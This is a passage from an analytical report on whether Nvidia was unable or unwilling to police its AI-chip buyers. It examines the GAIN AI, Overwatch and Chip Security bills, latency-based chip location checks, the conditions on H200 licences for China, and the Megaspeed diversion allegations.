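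Legal risk and the wish to keep Chinese customers are enough to explain Nvidia's opposition without assuming it lied about American buyers, which gives some support to the bad-law reading. However, Nvidia could have promised priority in its own contracts, using its own definitions and without government penalties. It could also have published its rules for allocating scarce chips, or let an auditor check them. Its September statements offered none of these, although each would have been an easy way to back up its claim. Nvidia seems to have wanted to stay free to decide who gets chips first, which fits the unwillingness reading better.

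### A stricter bill, and Banks's question

Banks and Warren then introduced a harsher bill on 30 April 2026, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) moved the duty to certify from the exporter to the government. BIS would have to send Congress each proposed licence for a country of concern at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days in summer. It would also have to certify that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips for Americans, and that enforceable measures would prevent the buyer from supporting a foreign military or intelligence service. BIS had already included a different form of the supply test in its H200 rule.

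This removed the exporter's risk of signing a false certificate, the most convincing practical objection to the GAIN AI Act. But the new bill, as introduced, would also have cancelled existing licences for such sales and blocked new ones until 14 days after the administration gave Congress a national AI strategy. A chipmaker that opposed it could have been protecting its sales, so the new bill is a poor test of whether the certificate was the real problem in 2025.

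The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. Brian Mast, its sponsor in the House, offered a version for the defence bill in June 2026, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. By 4 December, according to Eastland, the act was close to becoming law in a package with the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, was the last lawmaker whose agreement it needed, and he had approved its inclusion the day before. Eastland's anonymous sources said that negotiators had made few changes to the three bills.

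Congress had not yet passed the final defence bill, and the White House could still ask for changes. But Congress has passed such a bill every year for the last half century, so the chip measures had a far better chance of becoming law in it than as a separate bill.

Scott gave his approval shortly before opening the hearing at which Huang testified. When Huang said that the most advanced chips should go to American companies, Banks reminded him of Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang, who had called the bill detrimental a year earlier, answered that he didn't recall doing so and didn't know the bill's details.

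Huang could have reconciled his two positions by naming a provision he objected to, such as the clause about backlogs or the promise about foreign competition. If he really didn't know the details, his own opposition can't have depended on them, whatever Nvidia's lawyers thought of them. But he was answering a hostile senator on national television, and claiming not to know the bill may have seemed safer than defending a campaign against it.

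## Chip tracking: unable or unwilling?

The GAIN AI Act was about who gets chips first, while the Chip Security Act is about where chips go after suppliers sell them. The chip industry objected that tracking technology was untested and perhaps unworkable, so the dispute over the bill helps show whether suppliers were unable or unwilling to police their buyers.

### What the bill would require

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every controlled AI chip before anyone exported it, moved it between foreign countries, or transferred it within one.

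Licensed exporters would also have had to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, was in the wrong user's hands, or had been tampered with. Location checks would have kept producing such information, so suppliers could no longer have avoided it by asking few questions.

House members revised the bill over the following year. A draft dated 15 July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), named several acceptable ways of checking on chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In June Bill Huizenga, the bill's Republican sponsor in the House, offered a longer version for the defence bill, which the House Rules Committee published. Its acceptable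 methods include:

- inspections, in which someone periodically visits the approved site and counts the chips;
- attestations, in which an American company, its subsidiary or another body that the Commerce Department trusts periodically confirms that all the chips are accounted for;
- signals, in which the chip answers a message from a server at a known location;
- any other method that the department decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

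The department could set different methods for different regions and companies. It might accept a signed statement from Microsoft about a data centre in Malaysia, for example, but insist on signals or inspections for a little-known local firm.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's version, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the check must establish | Where the chip is | Whether someone has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern |
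| Methods | Software, firmware, hardware or physical means, with no examples | Inspections, attestations, signals and others |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year, after a public assessment of the options |
| Reports to BIS | Compulsory, on credible information of diversion or tampering | Left to the Commerce Department, which could require them whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip is not diverted |
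| Disabling chips | The department must study ways to modify smuggled chips | No instruction to require kill switches or geofencing |
| Waiver | None | Possible on grounds that include an undue burden on US competitiveness |

The 2026 version is milder in most respects, but its optional reporting rule could produce many false alarms. If a hypothetical supplier had a million chips abroad and ordinary network faults made 1% of them fail a check, it would have 10,000 failures to explain. The amendment allows for this by requiring the department to give companies reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before they report.

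As of 4 December 2026, negotiators had not released the final defence bill. Eastland described the bill's requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that it still allowed a choice of methods.

An official estimate of what the bill's mandates would cost private companies leaves out chip tracking itself. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) found that the mandates would cost companies less than a legal threshold of $214 million a year, but this covers only answering the government's requests for information. The budget office left out tracking because it does not class the conditions of an export licence as mandates. It also expected the government to refuse more licences under the bill, so suppliers would lose some sales. It put the government's own cost under the committee's version at $12 million up to 2031, to pay for the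 equivalent of ten extra staff.

### Measuring distance by delay

Satellite positioning works badly for chips in data centres, because the signals are too weak to get through the walls and are easy to fake. Researchers have therefore concentrated on timing. Transformer describes the method with help from Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The method uses "landmark" servers at known locations and the ability of modern AI chips to prove their identity with a secret cryptographic key.

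1. A landmark server sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, to make sure that this particular chip produced the reply, and records how long the exchange took.
4. The verifier converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. The verifier repeats the check from other landmarks to narrow the area, and at later dates to see whether the chip has moved.

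Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most about 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the landmark. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows for about 100 km of distance.

Suppose the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur and a Malaysian company has promised to keep its chips in the country. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km away, and the mainland is farther. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out China, but the chip could still be in Singapore or Thailand.

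A slow reply is much less informative. If it takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 2,500 km away, a range that includes Hainan and part of southern China. The chip might be there, or it might be in Malaysia behind a congested network. Routers and indirect cables add delay, so an honest operator can fail the check.

Location is also harder to verify near the Chinese border. Hanoi is only about 130 km from China, so a landmark there would have to receive a chip's reply within about 1.3 milliseconds to show that the chip is not in China. For a data centre in northern Vietnam, the verifier might need a landmark in or next to the building, or might do better to send an inspector.

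The method is hard to cheat because a smuggler can add delay but can't remove the time a signal needs to travel. Someone who extracted the key from a chip could still put it in another machine at the approved address and have that machine reply. Radio links also carry signals faster than fibre, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would take a 10-millisecond reply to mean only that the chip is within 1,500 km.

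A location check doesn't reveal who is using the chip. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, user and purpose as separate things to verify. If a Chinese AI developer rents 5,000 chips in Kuala Lumpur over the internet, they can all pass every location check. The Chip Security Act would do little about this kind of remote access, which has to be addressed with know-your-customer checks.

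The check also does not stop a theft. ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, an Israeli news report, notes that a signal exposes smuggling only after it has happened. A smuggler could also keep the chips offline, as some legitimate operators do for security. But if 10,000 chips in one building all stopped responding in the same week, BIS would know where to send an inspector, whereas at present it may not learn that anything is wrong.

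### Kill switches and Chinese suspicion

Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* quotes Nvidia's post of 5 August 2025 against kill switches and backdoors (hidden ways into a chip). The company argued that these features would give hackers a way in, and that a hardware switch would be a permanent flaw the user couldn't control. It compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that let the government decipher users' calls, and said that malicious parties could tamper with it.

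A location check is neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. A chip that replies late, or not at all, keeps working as before. Nvidia drew a similar distinction, saying that phone-finding features differ from a hardware backdoor because they are optional software that the user controls. Its post therefore did not rule out optional location software, which the company launched four months later.

Still, Nvidia had some reason to worry about where tracking might lead. The Senate bill of May 2025 called for a study of ways to change how smuggled chips function. It would also have required the Commerce Department to mandate any mechanism from that study that the department considered appropriate, which could have included a kill switch. The House draft of 15 July removed that part of the study and added the clause about kill switches. The draft is dated three weeks before Nvidia's post, but Nvidia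 may not have seen it by then.

The clause is also weaker than some of the bill's supporters claim. It states only that nothing in the bill directs the Commerce Department to require kill switches, whereas the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" them. A later administration that wanted kill switches could argue that it was free to require them, and a court would have to decide.

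At least one of the bill's original House sponsors does want to go further. Before the bill was introduced, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. In November 2026 he said he would propose a stricter law the next year, requiring advanced chips to verify their licence before connecting, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. A company that wanted to keep remote control out of its products could reasonably oppose a mild tracking law for fear of the next one, much as American employers once fought national labour laws.

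Nvidia also had to consider its Chinese customers. A few days before the post, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, announced that it was investigating whether H20 chips had tracking or shutdown features. Transformer reported that the tracking bill appeared to have fuelled the Chinese concerns. The Trump administration had only recently agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales in China. If Nvidia had endorsed location checks that week, it might have lost those sales again.

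Nvidia's post is therefore weak evidence of what the company would have asked of a cloud company in Malaysia. It also suggests another reason for Nvidia's later change of course, separate from any threat in Congress. By August 2026 Nvidia's sales to Chinese data centres had almost disappeared, so it had less to lose if tracking offended Chinese buyers.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also argued that a location requirement would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that depend on American chips. That is a fair concern about compulsory software on millions of machines, since every added program can contain mistakes. But the risk depends on which method the government or the supplier chooses. The timing method doesn't expose the data a chip is processing, and an in-person inspection adds no software.

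### "Potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association made the industry's main technical objection in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* of 3 March 2026. Its president, John Neuffer, said it could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". The association represents Nvidia and AMD, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, and Intel is also a member. The statement is some evidence of what AMD and Intel thought, but an association may take a harder line than some of its members would alone.

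Neuffer objected to mechanisms on the chip. That objection reasonably fit the Senate bill, which required exporters to have chips "outfitted" with security mechanisms. It fits less well with the version the House committee approved three weeks after his statement, under which audits or legal attestations could suffice, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Counting servers in a building is plainly feasible, though inspections may be expensive or inspectors easy to deceive.

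Evidence also suggested that the signal method could work. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 IAPS study, judged a software-only version feasible in the near future. It estimated that a system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Foster told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and the independent experts it interviewed agreed. Transformer reported that researchers had demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100.

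A worldwide network would cost more than the study's estimate. Transformer reported that IAPS researchers say it would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Renting existing cloud servers, as the H100 demonstration did, might be cheaper. Even the higher figure is small for an industry that sells billions of dollars' worth of AI chips every month. But neither figure includes the staff needed to investigate failed checks, who could easily cost more than the servers.

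In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that signals were the cheapest of the bill's options, according to Infobae's account of a report in MIT Technology Review. The magazine also called them the hardest to evade. The cost finding is only relative, so it doesn't show that tracking is cheap. But it weakens the idea that chipmakers needed inspections as a cheaper alternative to the on-chip mechanisms they disliked.

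The original deadline was harder to defend. Major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years, and the Senate bill allowed 180 days. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks and helps fund Transformer's publisher, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already in its processors, so software might be enough. IAPS gave six months as one estimate of the shortest time needed. The 2026 version allowed a year and did not direct the department to require physical changes to chips, which resolves most of the objection to the deadline.

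Chip tracking is better described as untested than infeasible, because nobody had run location checks on millions of chips in dozens of countries while smugglers tried to defeat them. Transformer reported that the association and other industry groups asked in July 2025 for a full review of feasibility and technical standards before Congress legislated. The June 2026 version includes a public assessment before the rules take effect, but the law would already require some form of tracking.

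Chipmakers could have done some of that testing themselves. The IAPS study suggested in 2024 that chip designers experiment with the technology on their own initiative. A supplier could have started with 500 chips at one willing cloud company, without a law requiring it or a promise that the method would work everywhere.

Foster's account suggests that Nvidia thought it could comply. He told MIT Technology Review that its representatives had said in technical conversations that of course they could do it, but that they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account or respond to requests for comment. Infobae and ynet both repeat the story, but it comes from a single interview with Foster, a sponsor of the bill, so they don't corroborate each other.

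Even if Foster's memory is accurate, an engineer who says a company can do something may mean only that the chips have the right functions, not that the company can do it within 180 days or catch a determined smuggler. Foster also said he had not asked why Nvidia did not use tracking tools voluntarily if they were technically possible. Nvidia's answer to that would have been more useful than its answer about feasibility.

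### The software Nvidia already had

Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, three months before the association called tracking potentially infeasible. The software is mainly meant to help customers run large numbers of chips. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that a customer installs a small program in its data centre, which collects information from the machines and sends it to Nvidia's cloud platform. A dashboard there lets a company with sites in several countries view all its equipment at once, or a single site or machine.

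Most of the information on the dashboard is about performance and maintenance, such as whether a server is overheating, a network connection is weak or two machines are running different software. The dashboard also shows where the chips are. Infobae reported that Nvidia told Reuters the tool could identify the country the chips are in, but would not say whether it would help against smuggling.

Jacobs says that the software can't disable a chip or change its behaviour. Its code is open source, so anyone can inspect it, and customers manage the agent themselves. These features address several of the complaints that Nvidia and its association had made about tracking. They also make the software weak against smuggling, because at launch an operator could decline to install it, and a shell company planning to send its servers to Shenzhen would very likely have done so.

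The launch therefore did not disprove everything the association said. A tool that helps an honest customer find its own chips won't necessarily catch a dishonest one. The agent reports a location, but that doesn't show it would keep reporting the truth if the operator tampered with it. The signal method is designed to address that problem by having a landmark outside the operator's control measure the delay. Nvidia's tool could meet some of the bill's requirements, as *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* puts it, but probably not all of them.

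The software's reach was also still fairly limited a year later. It covered more than 100,000 chips on 30 November 2026, when Nvidia made it compulsory for foreign neoclouds, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. One very large data centre can hold about that many.

### Which objections survive

Fleet Intelligence largely refutes the claim that suppliers had no technical means to start tracking. The association may have been right that no one had a proven worldwide system, and it had to speak for companies whose chips might differ from Nvidia's. But Nvidia didn't need a worldwide system to set a voluntary condition. It could have required a few customers in the countries where smugglers usually operate to run the agent, and visited any that refused or whose chips disappeared from the dashboard.

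Some of the remaining objections apply only to a law. One is that a legal deadline would take effect whether or not the tool is ready. Both versions of the bill would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, which a foreign government might dislike more than a dashboard that its own companies control. And Foster's plans give chipmakers reason to fear that officials would use a tracking law as the basis for remote shut-offs. These are good arguments for the bad-law reading, since a company could hold all of them and still choose to track its chips.

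Foreign buyers' distrust is a problem for voluntary tracking too. *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an opinion article in Dataquest, argues that the bill would raise doubts about American AI products in the countries Washington wants as customers, and that Congress should give BIS more money and staff instead. Open code and customer control over the agent reduce this distrust but don't remove it, especially once a customer knows that American officials can use the results in an audit.

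Tracking might also win chipmakers some customers. Both versions of the bill required the Commerce Department to consider easing exports of chips with good security mechanisms, so a supplier with reliable tracking might be able to sell to more countries. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology told Congress that the bill would make American chipmakers more competitive, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. Those companies might hope to sell the tracking, so their forecast warrants the same caution as the chipmakers' warnings.

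On balance, the evidence suggests that Nvidia was unwilling rather than unable to require chip tracking, at least from December 2025. It had a tool that reported location, the cost estimates were low, and its market share was large enough that it could have made the tool a condition of sale for its riskiest customers. Instead, it left the decision to customers for almost a year. Nvidia might say that it was testing new software before requiring it, which would be ordinary practice. That explanation would be more convincing if the company had announced at launch that it was considering a requirement, or had been willing to say whether the tool could help catch smugglers.

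## The H200 licences: buyer checks as the price of a sale

The measures that chipmakers fought in Congress offered them little in return, but the licences for Nvidia's H200 chip would allow sales that Nvidia wanted. Several of the licence conditions concerned the buyer. One would have required Chinese customers to check who was using their chips. Reuters reported in February 2026 that Nvidia had not agreed to that condition.

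### A sale Nvidia had asked for

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could ship the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. *US to allow Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China, Trump says* (Shakil and Jones, 2025) reported that the same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and other American companies. The H200 is from Nvidia's Hopper generation, one behind the Blackwell chips that Trump continued to withhold. A longer report carried by LexisNexis describes the decision as a compromise. Officials did not want to send China the best chips, but believed that sending none would help Huawei sell its own.

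Nvidia said that selling to customers "vetted by the Department of Commerce" struck a "thoughtful balance", DW reported. The company thus endorsed government vetting of its buyers before BIS set out what that would involve. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Letter to Lutnick on H200 sales*, Senate critics said the decision to allow the sales followed a "charm offensive" that reportedly included personal lobbying by Huang.

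Nvidia had a lot to gain from selling H200s to China. Chinese technology companies had ordered more than 2 million of the chips by the end of December, and Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to a Reuters report relayed in ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. At the planned price of about $27,000 each, the orders were worth about $54 billion.

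### What an exporter had to certify

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its rule on 15 January 2026. It applies to chips below two performance limits and names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. An exporter that wanted case-by-case review had to certify or show that:

- the sale would not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times, or divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for Americans;
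- exports of the chip to China and Macau would total no more than half of what it had shipped to customers in the United States since launch, measured by processing performance;
- an independent American laboratory would test samples from every shipment in the United States;
- the chips were not for military use or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and no prohibited user would get remote access to them;
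- the buyer had described its physical security and its know-your-customer procedures for preventing such access;
- BIS had a list of the intended cloud customers who were located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other places;
- a buyer that rented out the chips would not pass on the weights of models trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission, or let prohibited users reach those models remotely.

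Under the volume limit, if American customers had received a million H200s, China could receive up to 500,000. The allowance would stop growing once American customers switched to newer models.

Many people also saw the laboratory test as a way for the government to collect its 25%, according to another Reuters report on LexisNexis. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and BIS would still presume denial for chips exported to China from abroad, so Nvidia had to bring them through the United States first. The administration had raised tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains.

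The restriction on model weights is close to a condition on AI development, but it concerns who receives a finished model.

Nvidia would collect and certify the paperwork, but the buyer would do most of the checking. If a Chinese cloud company described a sound screening procedure, and a year later a military laboratory rented some of its chips under a false name, Nvidia would have assured BIS that no such user would get access, despite having no control over the rental. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns exporters of this kind of "certification risk". The government would also depend on Chinese companies to screen their own customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says the decision raised immediate questions about enforceability.

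### The checks, or the way officials drafted them?

At the start of February, Chinese customers were holding back orders until they knew the licence conditions, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Standard's *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review*. The next day, Reuters published *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions* (Freifeld, 2026), in which a person familiar with the matter said the government had been ready for about two weeks to approve a sale to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Nvidia had not accepted several conditions, including the know-your-customer requirement "as now drafted".

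Nvidia replied that it was an intermediary between the government and the buyers, who would have to comply. "Although KYC is important, KYC is not the issue," a spokesperson said, referring to know-your-customer checks. The company said the conditions had to be "commercially practical", or the market would continue to move to foreign alternatives.

In this reply, Nvidia doesn't deny that it had withheld its agreement, but it does deny objecting to customer checks as such. The text of the rule gives that denial some support. The list of remote users had to include customers from China, which for a Chinese cloud company might be nearly all of them. A company that planned to rent H200s to 5,000 Chinese start-ups would have had to give a foreign government all their names before it received any chips, and it might not yet have known who they all were. A supplier could want to keep the chips away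 from China's army and still think this unworkable.

However, a buyer could have shortened the list by keeping the chips for its own models. Nvidia would also lose a sale if a buyer could meet a condition but preferred not to, so it had a commercial reason to call such a condition impractical. In its statement, Nvidia did not identify the wording it disliked or suggest a better check.

Nvidia also said it could not accept or reject licence conditions on its own, which is true in that a buyer has to agree too. But the second LexisNexis report explains that the Commerce Department may send proposed conditions to the applicant, and the applicant can suggest changes. As the applicant, Nvidia had a say in the terms, so its refusal to accept a draft may have been ordinary negotiation.

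Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a hearing on 10 February that Nvidia "must live with" the "very detailed" terms that officials had worked out with the State Department, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026). Asked whether he trusted the Chinese to respect the restrictions, he deferred to Trump.

The dispute is some evidence that chipmakers are unwilling to set conditions on buyers. Nvidia resisted buyer checks even though the buyer would do most of the work and a large sale depended on them. Its stated reason fits the view that chipmakers object to bad laws, but one anonymous account of an unpublished draft isn't enough to show whether that was the real reason.

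### Few sales, and then none

As of 24 February, Nvidia had still sold no H200s to China, a senior Commerce Department official told a House committee (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). The next day, Nvidia said it had a licence for a small number, subject to inspection in the United States and a 25% duty (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China*, 2026). BIS does not publish individual licences, so outsiders can't tell whether Nvidia accepted the February wording or officials softened it.

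In March Huang said that Nvidia had licences for "many customers in China" and was restarting production, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026). Washington eventually approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

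By then Beijing's restrictions mattered at least as much as Washington's. Chinese officials wanted companies to rely less on American technology. In July they reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and others that they could buy limited quantities of H200s for training models but should favour Chinese chips for running them. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a report by The Information that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. The first deliveries under China's case-by-case import licences came in August. Most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

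In November two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. At $27,000 a chip, the stockpile would be worth about $16 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. The buyers may not yet have taken ownership of most of the chips, or the estimate may have been too high.

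Chinese companies still wanted the H200. CNA reported that by the end of October, mainland sellers were offering a server with eight of them for about $900,000, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Some buyers had received chips under American licences, so they must have agreed to some conditions. Either Nvidia was too pessimistic when it warned that impractical terms would prevent "any sales", or its warning got the terms changed.

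Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and then its interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

If Nvidia chose to stop selling, it set a stricter condition than the licences did, because it refused every buyer in the country. The timing is consistent with Nvidia acting under pressure, since Huang had resigned the week before and BIS had filed its remote-access rule the previous day. In CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, Dilin Wu, a strategist at the brokerage Pepperstone, said Nvidia seemed to be trying to "reassure regulators that compliance comes first".

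But Nvidia may have had little left to give up. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology told TechCrunch that China had largely refused delivery even before the halt (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). The licensed products had also brought in only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter. The halt would be better evidence of restraint if Beijing opened its market and Nvidia still declined to sell.

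### The US-supply test as law and as licence

The H200 rule included a requirement much like the main one in the GAIN AI Act. Huang was still attacking that bill six weeks before BIS published the rule.

| | GAIN AI Act, amendment of September 2025 | H200 rule, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to American buyers | At least 15 business days, then preference for those who ask | None |
| American orders | No backlog for the same or a comparable chip | No delay to orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times |
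| Factory capacity | No foreseeable reduction in capacity for Americans | No diversion of capacity for similar or better chips |
| Volume | No limit | Half of US shipments |
| Price | No better terms for foreign buyers | No such requirement |

The rule left out the GAIN AI Act's public notice and right of first refusal, but its volume limit was stricter and its test of American orders covered more products. An application without the certificate would have faced a presumption of denial, so Nvidia almost certainly signed one for the licences it received. That weakens the trade association's claim that companies would find the Act's certificate "virtually impossible" to sign. However, the rule's allowance for normal lead times did address one of the association's complaints, which gives some support to the bad-law reading.

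Nvidia may also have had trouble meeting the supply test in practice. It told Reuters in December that licensed sales to China would not affect its ability to supply American customers, but it had also asked TSMC to make more H200s, ServerNews reported. In TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued, as critics had of the H20, that selling more chips to China would mean fewer for American companies. If that was true of the new H200s, the certificate would have been hard to sign honestly.

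Nvidia didn't have to change its mind to oppose the bill and accept the rule. Suppose sales to China are worth 10 to a supplier without a priority test and 7 with one. If the supplier expects to make the sales anyway, it loses 3 when a law adds the test, so it fights the law. If the government is blocking the sales and offers to allow them with the test, the supplier gains 7, so it accepts. Nvidia wasn't free to sell the H200 in China in 2025, but it was lobbying for permission and had reason to oppose a law that would attach new conditions.

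AMD faced the same written terms because the rule also named its MI325X, so a Chinese company couldn't have avoided the checks by buying from AMD instead, though it could have turned to Huawei. If Nvidia had adopted the checks voluntarily, it could have lost customers to AMD and would not have received an export licence in return. In March officials were also considering a limit of 75,000 chips per Chinese customer that would have counted both companies' products, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). AMD had not responded to a request for comment on Trump's decision.

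## Conditions Nvidia has set on its own customers

In the H200 dispute, the US government wrote the conditions and Nvidia decided whether to accept them. Nvidia has also set its own conditions on customers, some of them years before Congress took up chip tracking. These are better evidence of its willingness to set conditions than its statements about bills, though much of the recent evidence comes from anonymous sources.

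### Restrictions that protected Nvidia's sales

Nvidia's GeForce graphics cards are meant for gamers and cost far less than its data-centre chips. By 2017 some companies were filling server rooms with them to save money. Late that year Nvidia changed the licence for the GeForce driver, the software that lets a computer use the card, to forbid most use in data centres. The licence made an exception for blockchain processing, which includes cryptocurrency mining. A company that ran AI software on the cards in a data centre would break the licence even if it owned them outright. Nvidia said the cards weren't designed to run around the clock in data centres, but the restriction also pushed commercial buyers towards more expensive products.

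In early 2021, gamers were struggling to find graphics cards because cryptocurrency miners were buying so many. Nvidia designed its new RTX 3060 to run at about half speed when it detected mining of Ethereum, a popular cryptocurrency, and launched a separate line of processors for miners. It later put the limiter on other gaming cards. Within weeks of the RTX 3060's launch, however, Nvidia mistakenly released a test driver that removed the limiter from that card, and miners later found other ways around it.

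Both restrictions governed what customers did with hardware they had already bought, often from a shop Nvidia didn't own. No export rule required either. Nvidia could therefore set conditions on people beyond its direct customers when it had a commercial reason to, even if it couldn't make every user obey. But the restrictions protected its more profitable products and its relationship with gamers, so they don't show that it would accept a condition that cost it money.

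### Megaspeed and the denials

Nvidia's best-documented refusal to supply an AI customer concerns Megaspeed. Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, traces the company to 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state-backed investors, created a unit in Singapore. Megaspeed later spent about $2 billion on Nvidia's AI processors.

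In June 2025 the US Commerce Department and the Singapore police questioned Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive who is not related to Jensen Huang. That month, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list. Nvidia didn't disclose this until November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*, which relays a New York Times investigation.

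When the Times first reported suspicions about Megaspeed in October 2025, Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China, Shilov reported. The next month, Jensen Huang told Bloomberg Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips. In autumn 2026, he called his dealings with Megaspeed "completely normal" and said Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there, according to Tom's Hardware.

Senator Warren asked him about the Bloomberg interview at the December hearing. He replied that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, Engadget reported. He also said he had learned in 2024 of government investigations into Megaspeed, but couldn't recall when he found out about the no-sell listing.

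The listing shows that Nvidia's top lawyer had serious doubts about a very large customer while the company's public statements expressed none. It doesn't prove that the denials were false, because a supplier can cut off a customer on suspicion without concluding that the customer broke the law. In his written testimony, Huang said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to "any customer it believed was diverting" them. A company could truthfully say this even if it had barely investigated its customers.

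The block may also have failed. Shipping records show that more than $800 million worth of Nvidia hardware reached a Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia between October 2025 and February 2026, according to the Times investigation. The records list most of it as containing Blackwell chips. The newspaper gave Nvidia some of the records, but the company has not explained the shipments. Server makers might have been filling older orders, or a check on the parent company's name might have missed the subsidiary. Only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on global trade compliance, Korea JoongAng Daily reports, and since 2022 the company has spent more on lobbying in Washington than on expanding that team.

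Nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted chips, and the company denies wrongdoing. Its internal records, which Reuters reviewed, describe large deals to provide computing power to an Alibaba subsidiary and others. They don't identify the final users or show that hardware went to China, according to Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*. In late November, Bloomberg found evidence of Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed, but it is unclear how the most powerful rack there got to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

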